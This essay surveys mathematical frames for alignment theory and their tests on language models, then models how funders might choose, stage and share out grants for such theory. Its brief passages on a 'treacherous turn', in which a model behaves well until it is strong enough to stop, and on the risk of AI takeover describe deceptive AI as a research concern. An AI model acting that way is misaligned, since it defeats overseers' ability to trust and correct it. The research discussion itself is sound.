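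Others have since extended the theory. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) derives the prediction that systems that learn from rewards should move in stages from simple, poor strategies to complex, good ones. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) uses the theory to study how much each training example matters at different stages. However, a November 2026 review, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, concludes that the evidence for λ is largely retrospective. Researchers have looked back after training and matched changes in λ to known events, but nobody has yet used it to predict a transition before it happened.

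### Computational mechanics

In 1989 the physicists James Crutchfield and Karl Young described what a perfect predictor has to remember about the past. It can treat two pasts as the same only if they imply the same probabilities for every possible future. When a process with hidden states generates the data, the predictor needs a belief state, which is the probability of each hidden state given the data so far.

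*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a process that endlessly repeats a 0, a 1 and a random digit that is either 0 or 1. An observer who joins at an unknown point gives each position in the cycle a probability of 1/3. If the observer then sees a 1, it is twice as likely to be the fixed 1 as a random 1, so the random digit comes next with probability 2/3 and the fixed 0 with probability 1/3. If a second 1 follows, the observer knows that the next digit is the fixed 0, because the process can produce 11 only as the fixed 1 followed by a random 1.

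Belief states can differ even when they give the same prediction for the next digit. After either 01 or 10, the next digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, but the digit after that is certainly 0 in the first case and is 1 three times out of four in the second. Training a network only to predict the next digit therefore still favors keeping the two cases apart, since the difference affects the prediction one step later.

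Shai and colleagues tested whether trained networks keep such distinctions. They trained a small transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, on a process with three hidden states. Each belief state is a point in a triangle, and for this process the points form an intricate fractal. The researchers recorded the network's 64 activations for every possible input and looked for the flat projection that best matched the predicted points. The fractal appeared in the projection, even when they fitted it to 20% of the data and checked it on the rest. When they shuffled the belief states among the inputs, all the points collapsed to the centre of the triangle.

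A second process produces two random digits and then a 1 if they differ or a 0 if they match. It has 36 belief states, and many of them give the same prediction for the next digit. The distances between the network's internal representations matched the distances between belief states with an R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match. For distances between next-digit predictions, R² was only 0.31. The full pattern was spread across the network's layers, with no single layer containing all of it.

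The theory specifies what information a perfect predictor must keep, but it does not require a network to store that information in a form that a linear projection can recover. A transformer built by hand solves the second task perfectly without storing the information that way. The linear pattern in trained networks was therefore partly an experimental discovery. The experiments also used only three to five hidden states and two or three symbols, while language models use more than 50,000 symbols.

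In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) moved the test to real language models. They used six open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with up to 9 billion parameters, without further training. Each prompt was a string of 20,000 letters, in the form "F Q V F Q", generated by one of 40 hidden processes. They designed 30 of these processes for the study, so the models are unlikely to have been trained on them. The models' predictions stopped improving after 5,000 to 10,000 letters. When the researchers then estimated the belief states from the activations, R² in the best layer was between 0.83 and 0.99 for every combination of model and process.

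Researchers also changed the model's activations to encode a different belief. The model's predictions moved towards those the inserted belief implied, and inserting a random belief did not have this effect. This is much better evidence than a match alone, because it suggests that the model uses the information.

Balcells and colleagues note that they chose processes the models could predict well, and that the smallest model did poorly on some of them. They also report that even letters with no long-range pattern gave fairly high R² values for most processes. A belief state includes the next-letter prediction, and they couldn't rule out that this part produced the whole effect on the model's output. Adam Shai and Paul Riechers worked on both this study and the original, so it isn't an independent replication.

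*Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) shows how a transformer's design distorts the ideal pattern, and *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) extends the approach to agents that interact. The second paper also notes that control theorists have used belief states since 1965, so only part of the credit is due to Crutchfield's frame. His frame added a way to calculate exactly which belief states a process leads to, which gave Shai and colleagues a pattern to look for.

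### Logical induction

Probability theory usually assumes that a reasoner sees every consequence of what it knows, which real reasoners don't. Anyone who knows the definition of π has enough information to work out its quadrillionth digit, but most people could only say that it is a 7 with probability 1/10. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI published *Logical Induction*, which treats such beliefs as market prices. A contract pays $1 if a mathematical statement turns out to be true, and its price is the reasoner's probability for that statement.

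The prices count as reasonable if no trader with an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. If the market kept charging 50 cents for contracts that pay $1 if a distant digit of π is 7, a trader could sell them and make an average of about 40 cents on each. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that an algorithm can produce such prices. They also proved that any such algorithm learns to give patternless digits the right probabilities and comes to trust its own future beliefs in a sensible way.

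The algorithm is far too slow for practical use, and its guarantees hold only in the long run, so they don't show how good its beliefs are at any particular time. It has mainly helped theorists think about older puzzles, such as how a reasoner can trust itself. *We are confused about agency*, an essay by someone who works in agent foundations, notes that self-improving systems built from theories like this one tend to be less practical than ordinary machine learning.

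### Infra-Bayesianism

An ordinary Bayesian learner starts with a list of hypotheses and can go badly wrong if the truth is not on the list. The list is bound to be incomplete when the world contains other agents at least as complicated as the learner. In 2020 Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel proposed infra-Bayesianism, in which a hypothesis can leave part of the world unspecified. Such a hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, and the agent chooses the action x with the best worst case:

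max over x of (min over P of the expected reward)

An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can allow a range of probability distributions. Suppose one bet always pays $60, and another pays $100 with an unknown probability between 0.4 and 0.9. A Bayesian who considers every value in that range equally likely expects $65 from the second bet and takes it. An infra-Bayesian agent that doesn't assign probabilities to the values in the range counts only on the lowest expected payoff, $40, and takes the $60. The theory also includes a rule for learning from observations without abandoning a plan that was good at the start.

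Kosoy's *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) applied the idea to bandit problems, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs. It proved that a learner can do well on a large class of these problems, but left open when the calculations would be fast enough to carry out. It described reinforcement learning, where actions change the learner's later situation, as a natural next step.

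*On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, October 2026) partly answered the question about speed. In each round of the game it studies, an adversary picks any distribution that the true hypothesis allows. The learner's regret is how much less total reward it gets than it could have guaranteed by knowing that hypothesis. For one special case, Kosoy and Pathak found an efficient learner whose regret over T rounds grows roughly as √T, which is about the best possible. Playing a hundred times as many rounds then cuts the average shortfall per round to about a tenth. They also proved that several slightly more general problems are NP-hard, so those problems almost certainly have no efficient solution. They call the work "a small step" towards the efficient learners that alignment may need.

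*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) presents the first working infra-Bayesian learning agent. The agent handles simple problems with a few possible outcomes, in which choices have no lasting consequences. Its worst-case regret was lower than that of ordinary learners. An agent designed for the worst case should do better on that measure, so the result mainly shows that the theory can be turned into a working program.

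Another test used Newcomb's problem, in which an accurate predictor puts $1 million in a closed box only if it expects the agent to leave a visible $1,000 behind. The infra-Bayesian agent left the $1,000, the choice that pays best. Some older decision theories are usually thought to recommend the same choice, so this is not strong evidence for infra-Bayesianism in particular. Neither test involved a language model.

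### Natural abstractions

John Wentworth hypothesizes that very different minds will settle on many of the same concepts, because the world makes some summaries more useful than others. If this is right, an AI system might have something close to the human concept of a tree, or even of a person's wishes, and people could find that concept in the system and refer to it.

Wentworth and David Lorell made the idea precise with "natural latents". A natural latent is a variable with two properties. Once a mind knows its value, learning one part of the data doesn't help it predict the others, and the mind can still work out the value if any one part is missing. The bias of a coin tossed 1,000 times is an example. Given the bias, the tosses are independent, and the bias can be estimated almost as well from 999 tosses as from 1,000. Wentworth and Lorell proved that if two minds make the same predictions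 about the data and each has a natural latent for it, then each latent can be calculated from the other, at least approximately.

Researchers have found that separately trained networks often represent the same things in similar ways. This is what we would expect if the hypothesis were true, but the similarity could also come from training on similar data. A direct test would be to find a variable inside a network that meets both conditions and check whether it matches a human concept. The research survey Shallow Review describes the aim of work in this area as a theory of how minds learn concepts and how to translate between different collections of them. The theorem is still some way from providing that theory.

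Wentworth warned that when theory moves faster than expected and practice moves slower, theory may be losing touch with reality, although he wasn't very worried at the time. A critic quoted this in the discussion of Altair's *Agent foundations* and added that Wentworth later tried and failed to turn the theory into a useful product. The critic took this as a sign that Wentworth was elevating a model over reality. One failed product is weak evidence for that, but comparing the progress of theory and practice is a reasonable test to keep applying.

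### Why so few tests on language models

Agent foundations is supposed to apply to any agent, whatever it is made of. When MIRI researchers set out much of its agenda in the mid-2010s, they had few artificial systems worth testing. Since 2022, anybody has been able to experiment on language models that at least imitate agents, and researchers can examine the insides of many of them. Critics therefore ask why theorists so rarely check whether a model updates its beliefs like an infra-Bayesian agent, or whether its concepts are natural latents. Asking a chatbot what it would do in Newcomb's problem hardly counts as such a check, because it doesn't require a mathematical theory of agency.

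One commenter under *Agent foundations* compared the field to string theory, drawing on the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder's criticisms. In the commenter's view, both fields put their subject out of reach of experiment, which agent foundations does by studying idealized superintelligent systems. The commenter also thought that both fields use observations mainly as targets to fit their theories to.

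Altair replied that the goal is testable predictions about current systems. The commenter answered that the field still worked by studying idealized systems, and asked to see a prediction. Altair denied that most researchers in the field work that way, naming Garrabrant and Wentworth among others, and suggested that the commenter didn't know the full range of the field's work. That may well be true, but Altair offered no prediction, and had said elsewhere in the discussion that no theory was ready to make one.

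Another participant did predict that language models, without special training, would be fairly good at predicting data generated according to Ray Solomonoff's theory of ideal prediction, and reported that they were. In that theory, every computer program is a possible explanation of the data, and shorter programs count for more. Peter Bloem has apparently also shown that training on similar artificial data improves a model's predictions of text. The participant called the connection "very loose", and a good general-purpose predictor might pass such a test whatever theory it resembled. Still, the example shows that theorists can test some of these ideas on existing models.

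Theorists could also now study which parts of an AI model's behaviour resemble that of an agent pursuing goals, as the critic of Wentworth's work suggested. People behave like such agents in some ways but not in others, and the same is presumably true of models. Such a study would show where a theory of agents applies, and it could test Altair's view that current models do not display the phenomenon he studies.

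The lack of tests is probably due partly to technical obstacles. Shai and colleagues could calculate the belief states of a small process exactly and then look for them. Logical induction describes the long-run behavior of a reasoner with enormous computing power, and it is unclear what trace this would leave in a real network. Natural latents look easier to test, since their definition refers only to variables and probabilities.

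*We are confused about agency* suggests that there may be no elegant theory of agents with limited computing power, because agency may be like biological life, which has some general principles but many different mechanisms. Even a system built on sound theory tends to become opaque as it runs. The author thinks safety depends less on understanding agency in general than on understanding particular problems, such as how a system can reliably let people correct it. A commenter replied that flaws in the current theory of ideal agents point to a better one, just as flaws in older ideas of space and time led to Einstein's. The author doubts that most science works like physics, but still thinks Kosoy and Appel should continue their general approach.

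### Whether the theories deserve the credit

Computational mechanics and singular learning theory are the two frames with the clearest results on trained networks, and both are much older than the transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017. Computational mechanics was 35 years old when it had its first striking success with transformers, and singular learning theory was about 24. Both had earlier uses elsewhere, and statisticians, for instance, used Watanabe's singular learning theory to choose between models. As with Copernicus's system and the kinetic theory of gases, researchers needed something to measure, and they benefited from a technology that other people had built for other reasons.

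Access to models can't be the whole explanation, because the supporters of infra-Bayesianism and natural abstractions have had access too. Mathematicians and physicists who knew the older theories also helped by coming to work on AI. In episode 38.2 of the podcast AXRP (2024), Jesse Hoogland credits the mathematician Daniel Murfet with proposing to apply singular learning theory to alignment.

The evidence that the theory itself contributed is stronger for computational mechanics than for singular learning theory. Other researchers had already found the state of the board inside a network trained on the game Othello without using computational mechanics, so somebody might have found belief states in the same way. But hardly anyone would have looked for the particular fractal they form without calculating it first, which is strong evidence for the theory, at least for small artificial processes.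 In the work on singular learning theory, λ showed when something was changing, but Hoogland and colleagues needed other tools to find out what, and earlier researchers had already discovered induction heads.

### Studying models and making them safe

None of these results has yet made a widely used AI system demonstrably safer. Knowing how a model tracks a hidden process that produces strings of letters may eventually help people find out how the model represents its users or overseers. But nobody can list the hidden states in natural text, so researchers can't calculate the right answer to compare with their findings. Shai and colleagues said in 2024 that larger settings would need new methods for this reason.

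Singular learning theory is closer to a practical use because it concerns training, which developers control. *Patterning* (2026) uses it to connect changes in the training data with changes in a network's internal structure. Several solutions can fit the training data equally well but behave differently on new data, and λ helps determine which of them a Bayesian learner prefers. If developers could steer a large model towards the solution they wanted, they could use the theory for alignment as well as for studying networks. They could also use it to make models more capable, or to steer them towards bad behaviour. In the 2024 interview, Hoogland said he hoped to be able to detect "someday" whether a model is planning a "treacherous turn", in which it behaves well until it is strong enough to stop doing so.

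In 2026, Murfet and Hoogland joined other researchers from their organization, Timaeus, and from the UK AI Security Institute to launch Resolution, a nonprofit for alignment theory. Its launch announcement mentions practical applications of singular learning theory to models with billions of parameters, but says that no nonprofit working on alignment theory has yet changed how companies train the largest models. The founders think singular learning theory can't solve alignment alone. It might show developers when to intervene in training, but they would still have to decide what behaviour to aim for and be able to recognize it.

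## Choosing which theory to fund when time may be short

Alignment theory funded now may take years to produce results, and funders don't know how many years they have. Several funders have published what they ask of applicants. Most of them want work that can be used early, but leave some room for theory that can't.

### What funders ask for

The Alignment Project, a fund that the British government launched with companies and charities in July 2025, received more than 800 applications from 42 countries in its first round. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, staff assessed each one for relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and team capability, and shortlisted 101. They then helped the shortlisted applicants with their budgets, plans and "theory of change", an account of how the research would lead to safer AI. Expert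 reviewers and a moderation board chose 60 projects. Funding totalled £27 million, or roughly £450,000 per project.

"Actionability" and a theory of change both favour projects with a planned use, but the fund still supported a good deal of mathematics and learning theory. One grant went to Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford for a new way of training neural networks. Ordinary training resembles a ball that rolls downhill with friction and stops in a valley that is hard to predict. In the new method, the ball moves without friction, following Hamilton's equations at constant energy, and the theory gives the probability of finding it in each valley. The project will test whether researchers can use this to steer training towards well-behaved solutions. It could satisfy either funding criterion because it starts from a general theory but includes a test that researchers can run soon.

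*Our priority research areas*, the UK AI Security Institute's guide for applicants, lists topics roughly from the most theoretical to the most empirical. For a time it also said to expect a new funding round in summer 2026. By August a later page, *The Alignment Project*, said a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, though the institute expected to offer other academic grants. A theorist who won £300,000 in the first round therefore can't count on a second grant from the same fund, even if the work is going well.

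In early 2025, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) published *A Call for AI Safety Research*, which offered about $40 million over five months for work in 21 areas. Its favourite areas included the use of interpretability for realistic tasks. It set a high bar for three areas, including conceptual work on the risks of powerful AI and entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligence. The theoretical study of why models generalize as they do was in neither group, yet Open Philanthropy argued in the same document that safety techniques for superhuman systems seem to need "a more principled theory" of how AI systems behave. The high bar may reflect how hard it is to tell good conceptual work from bad. Open Philanthropy also warned that its list was biased towards areas its evaluators already knew.

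Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder, comes closer to putting understanding first. Its paper *The Science of Trustworthy AI* compares today's AI development to alchemy and raises the question of when "goal" is the right concept for predicting what a system will do, which is a question about frames. The funder offered grants in two sizes, up to $1 million and from $1 million to more than $5 million, and said it was most interested in ambitious proposals for the larger ones. But every grant runs for one to three years, and Hermann Minkowski's spacetime would not have helped anyone predict anything new within that time.

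Open Philanthropy gave the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) $500,000 in 2016 despite strong reservations about its research. In 2017 it gave MIRI another $3.75 million over three years, partly because an outstanding machine-learning researcher had reviewed MIRI's logical induction result very favourably. Nine years later, logical induction still has no practical use. The reviewer may still have been right about the mathematics, but the case shows how much a large grant can depend on one person's judgement of one result.

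In January 2024 MIRI announced that it would put policy and public communication ahead of research, because it thought alignment research was extremely unlikely to succeed in time. Its agent foundations researchers left later that year. MIRI had concluded that the theory would probably arrive too late, not that it was useless.

### A model with a deadline

A simple formula separates how good a theory is from how soon it might pay off:

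expected value = p × V × P(latency < deadline)

Here p is the chance that the frame is fruitful at all, and V is what it would be worth if it came in time. The last factor is the chance that a fruitful frame produces something important before the deadline. Suppose a fruitful frame has the same chance of paying off every year, and its median latency is m years. The chance that it pays off within D years is then

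1 − 2^(−D/m)

Two statements from November 2026 can serve as a short and a long deadline. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, told an audience in Toronto that there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. In a debate on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median estimate of 2040 for full automation, 14 years away. Neither gave a date by which alignment theory must be finished. Christiano described a risk, not the most likely outcome, and automation need not end in catastrophe. The latencies below are invented.

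| Median latency | Chance of paying off within 3 years | Chance of paying off within 14 years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 50% | 96% |
| 30 years | 7% | 28% |

With the three-year deadline, the slow theory is the better use of the same money only if its p × V is more than about 7.5 times that of the fast theory. With the 14-year deadline, the threshold is about 3.5 times. Moving from Christiano's date to Erdil's therefore changes the comparison by a factor of only about two. People who disagree about whether to fund agent foundations probably differ by much more than that in how likely they think it is to be fruitful.

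This result depends on assuming a constant yearly chance of success, under which even a slow theory could succeed in its first few years. But a theory may need ten years of groundwork before it can produce anything usable. If its median is still 30 years, it has no chance of meeting the short deadline, and its chance of meeting the long one falls from 28% to 13%.

Funders don't know the deadline either. Suppose a funder thinks there is an 80% chance that the deadline is three years away and a 20% chance that it is 14 years away. The slow theory then has an 11% chance of paying off in time, and half of that chance comes from the 14-year deadline. Funding slow theory is largely a bet on having more time than expected, so a funder could reasonably ask applicants which of their results would be most valuable if the deadline is later than expected.

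Open Philanthropy admits in a footnote that fundamental research often takes decades to become useful, but gives three reasons why alignment theory might still be ready in time. AI might take many years to become dangerous, society might deliberately slow its development, or AI assistants might speed up the research. In the formula, the first two would move the deadline back and the third would shorten the latency.

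Another way to shorten the wait is to look for theories developed decades ago. Computational mechanics and singular learning theory were both decades old when researchers first applied them to transformers. With a three-year deadline, paying people to try old mathematics on language models looks much more promising than paying them to invent a new frame. These two successes are a biased guide to how often this works, though, because nobody has counted the old theories that people tried on neural networks without result.

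### Whether AI shortens the wait

AI systems now prove theorems very quickly. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a LessWrong analysis from early December 2026, djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved in the previous six months, more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025. djbinder also found no evidence that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples.

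Alignment theorists have some problems of this kind, such as working out which infra-Bayesian learners can run efficiently. Fast proofs would also help people abandon bad frames sooner. With them, Kelvin might have found out within a week whether vortex rings are stable.

But each of the hundred problems already had an exact statement, and much of the remaining work in agent foundations is writing such statements. Suppose a theory's median latency is 30 years, with ten spent proving and calculating and twenty spent finding the right definitions and something to apply them to. If AI did the proving and calculating instantly, the median would fall to about 20 years, and the chance of success within three years would rise only from 7% to 10%. If AI also made the rest ten times faster, the median would be two years and the chance would be 65%. AI's effect on the usefulness of theory therefore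 depends mostly on how good it is at finding definitions and applications.

Proofs that are easy to produce could also make it harder to choose between theories, because a funder may mistake a large number of correct theorems for progress. An observer of the vortex theorists could have made the same mistake in the 1880s.

In August 2026 Anthropic set AI agents to work on alignment problems with measurable results, such as reducing deception and sycophancy in small models. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. Anthropic chose these problems partly because objective benchmarks could catch the agents' mistakes. It cites an argument that automating alignment research is more dangerous where people must judge the results themselves, because they may miss errors. People currently have to judge most alignment theory this way.

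### How well people and models judge proposals

The best evidence on judging alignment research comes from Baig, Joren and Benton's *TASTE* (2026). They started from 93 project proposals for a four-month research fellowship and used a Claude model to write 135 new ones on similar questions. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the new proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers scoring each proposal. They first scored alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

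Before the discussions, two researchers preferred the same proposal in a pair only 53% of the time, barely more than the 50% expected by chance. After discussion, agreement rose to 68%, but only where the researcher reported strong confidence. It was higher still when the researcher had also scored the two proposals at least two points apart. Baig and colleagues built a test from 92 such pairs, using the researcher's preference as the correct answer, and estimated that experts would get 77% of them right.

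They also used the transcripts to find out why researchers disagreed. In 37% of cases, someone had misread the proposal, found it confusing, did not know of earlier work, or was unsure how fully the proposal had to answer the question. In another 44%, the researchers had different expectations about how AI systems behave, or weighed importance, novelty and feasibility differently. More careful reading could resolve most disagreements of the first kind but would do little for the others.

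The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, matched the experts' preference on 60% of the 92 pairs, and the other models were close to chance. Random guessing would usually score between 40% and 60%, so even Fable 5's result was barely distinguishable from chance. Swapping the order of two proposals could change a model's estimate by up to 25 percentage points. In a November rerun by Sarah Wang, two newer models scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

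Readers of *TASTE* thought the comparison was unfair to the models because the experts could talk to each other. Baig accepted that it would be more exact to conclude that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have discussed the proposals. Another reader worked out that the experts had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, too little for a considered opinion. Real grant reviewers usually spend longer and might agree more.

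Nobody carried out the proposals, which is a more basic limitation of the test for anyone funding theory. So the 77% measures whether experts share a taste, and that taste may be mistaken. The proposals were also all for short experiments with definite results. Experts would probably agree less about a new frame for agency, because it is harder to picture how one would succeed or fail.

Other tests of AI judgement are also discouraging. In *SoundnessBench* (2026), the open model Llama 3.3 accepted every research proposal that experts considered sound, but it caught only 5% of the unsound ones. With a more aggressive prompt, it caught 56% of the unsound proposals but rejected a quarter of the sound ones. The model is old, but the size of the change is a reason for funders to be wary of screening applications with a chatbot. An earlier benchmark, *TastyBench*, found models poor at predicting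 how quickly papers would gain citations, though a theory's citations are a weak guide to its use.

Models show the same weakness in their own research. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard the group expects of its employees. On research tasks, they tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. As of late 2026, AI makes theorems much easier to produce but doesn't help much in choosing which theory to build. Models are improving quickly, so this could soon change.

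### Grants in stages

If neither experts nor models can reliably pick the best theory, funders can rely less on picking by starting many projects with small grants and continuing only the promising ones. A funder with £3 million could give ten theories £100,000 each and then divide the remaining £2 million between the best two, instead of giving three theories £1 million each.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Grants* page describes a similar arrangement within a single project. The institute's Challenge Fund awards £50,000 to £200,000 and pays monthly in arrears, after the researchers report on their milestones. This limits how much the institute can lose on a project that stalls, but it suits universities better than small groups of theorists, who may have no other income while they wait to be paid.

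Funding in stages works well only if the test comes late enough to be informative. Suppose a frame has a 50% chance of being fruitful, and the median time to a first use for fruitful frames of its kind is three years. Three years without a use would then lower that chance to 33%. If the median were 30 years, the chance would fall only to 48%, so a funder who stopped after three years would have learned almost nothing about whether the frame was fruitful.

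Funders therefore have to test slow theories by something other than a finished use. A funder and a theorist could agree on a prediction the theory should make about a small trained network, or on a theorem whose failure would count against the whole approach. Reviewers could also check repeatedly whether the theory's supporters have been changing it to save it, as supporters of the vortex atom did.

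There is some evidence that the threat of cancellation makes people too cautious. The economists Florian Ederer and Gustavo Manso had volunteers run a simulated lemonade stand, where the default strategy was decent but a very different one was better. Volunteers paid only for second-half profits explored more and found better strategies than those paid for profits throughout. The prospect of losing the job early discouraged exploration. Running a simulated lemonade stand is very different from developing a theory of agency, but researchers facing a review in six months have a similar reason to choose safe problems.

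### Funding people

Khanduja (2024) argues in *The Paradox of Progress* that predicted impact is a poor guide and that funders should back talented people with interesting ideas. One example is Katalin Karikó, whose university demoted her in 1995 when she could not get grants for the messenger RNA research that later led to Covid vaccines. Another is Google, whose founders could not sell it for $1 million in 1999. Like TRACES, these examples start from successes, so they don't show how often rejected people turn out to be right.

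A 2011 study by Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso is better evidence. It compared biologists supported by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute with similarly accomplished biologists who depended on ordinary project grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The institute funds people for five years at a time, lets them change direction and is lenient about early failures. The Howard Hughes scientists produced nearly twice as many papers in the most-cited 1% and also more flops, which is what we would expect if the freedom encouraged them to take risks.

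The groups may still have differed in ability or in money, since the Howard Hughes institute looks for exceptional scientists and pays them well. The result is also hard to apply to alignment theory, because agent foundations has few results that outsiders can judge, whereas the biologists had records of discoveries that other laboratories could check. A funder who backs people in that field might end up choosing those with the best reputation among their friends. Mathematicians and physicists who move into alignment are easier to assess, because specialists in their original subject can vouch for their earlier work.

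### Lotteries and single votes

In a partial lottery, reviewers remove weak proposals and the funder draws winners at random from the rest. New Zealand's Health Research Council has awarded some of its grants for unconventional medical research this way since 2013. Reviewers don't have to rank proposals they can't tell apart. In a 2018 study of 25 applications to the NIH, Elizabeth Pier and colleagues found that reviewers' scores for the same application were no more alike than their scores for different applications.

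But those were all strong applications, and reviewers do better when quality varies more. Danielle Li and Leila Agha examined more than 130,000 NIH grants and found that, among funded projects, those scored one standard deviation worse had 15% fewer citations and 14% fewer later patents. A pure lottery would discard this information. Reviewers could instead decide the clear cases and leave the close ones to a lottery. The results of *TASTE* suggest this compromise, since the researchers agreed quite well when they were confident and saw a large difference, and hardly at all otherwise.

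A lottery also gives funders a fair comparison, which they rarely have. If the Alignment Project had drawn its 60 winners at random from the 101 shortlisted proposals, researchers could later have compared them with the 41 losers and measured what the money achieved. There is little evidence so far on whether projects chosen by lottery turn out better or worse. For theory without a use, the bigger problem is that reviewers who apply a criterion like actionability may reject it before the draw.

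A "golden ticket" addresses that problem more directly by letting one enthusiastic reviewer overrule the others. Suppose five reviewers give one proposal scores of 5, 2, 2, 2 and 2, and all give another a 3. The second has the higher average, 3.0 to 2.6, but the reviewer who gave the 5 could use a golden ticket to fund the first. Khanduja reports that America's National Science Foundation is trying this. The case for golden tickets rests partly on a randomized experiment by Karim Lakhani and colleagues. Reviewers who saw others' lower scores changed their own more than reviewers who saw higher ones, so discussion can make a panel more cautious.

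This makes the improvement reported in *TASTE* harder to interpret. Baig and colleagues measured agreement between people who had not spoken to each other, so the improvement can't simply come from two people persuading each other. But both pairs may have moved towards the same cautious view. Golden tickets have weaknesses too. A strange idea that only one expert likes is usually a bad idea, and the expert may be a friend of the applicant.

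### A fixed share for theory

A funder can also set aside part of its budget for theory without a named use, so that such theory competes only with other theory. This guards against theory being gradually crowded out, as critics of pragmatic interpretability fear. The NIH has reserved a small part of its budget for unusually risky research since 2004, and a 2012 evaluation rated the first winners' work as more innovative than work on ordinary grants. But the NIH had selected those winners as exceptional people, so it is unclear how much the reserved budget contributed. Biomedical research is also much easier to test than alignment theory.

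Under the deadline model alone, the best choice is to spend everything on whichever kind of theory has the higher expected value. Splitting the money makes sense because returns diminish, as the first few good theorists are easier to find than the next fifty. Suppose that quadrupling the money for either kind of theory doubles its expected value, and that p × V is five times as large for slow theory as for fast theory at equal spending. With the latencies in the table, the best share for slow theory is then 31% if the deadline is three years away and 67% if it is 14 years away. If p × V is the same for both, the shares fall to about 2% and 8%.

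A funder could therefore defend any share from almost nothing to two-thirds, depending on numbers that nobody can measure. Fixing the share in advance at least saves the funder from repeating the argument over every application. But the money will then be set aside even in a year without good theory proposals, and a funder who feels obliged to spend it will support weak work. Letting unspent money carry over would reduce that pressure, though a funder who expects Christiano's deadline may not want to save for later.
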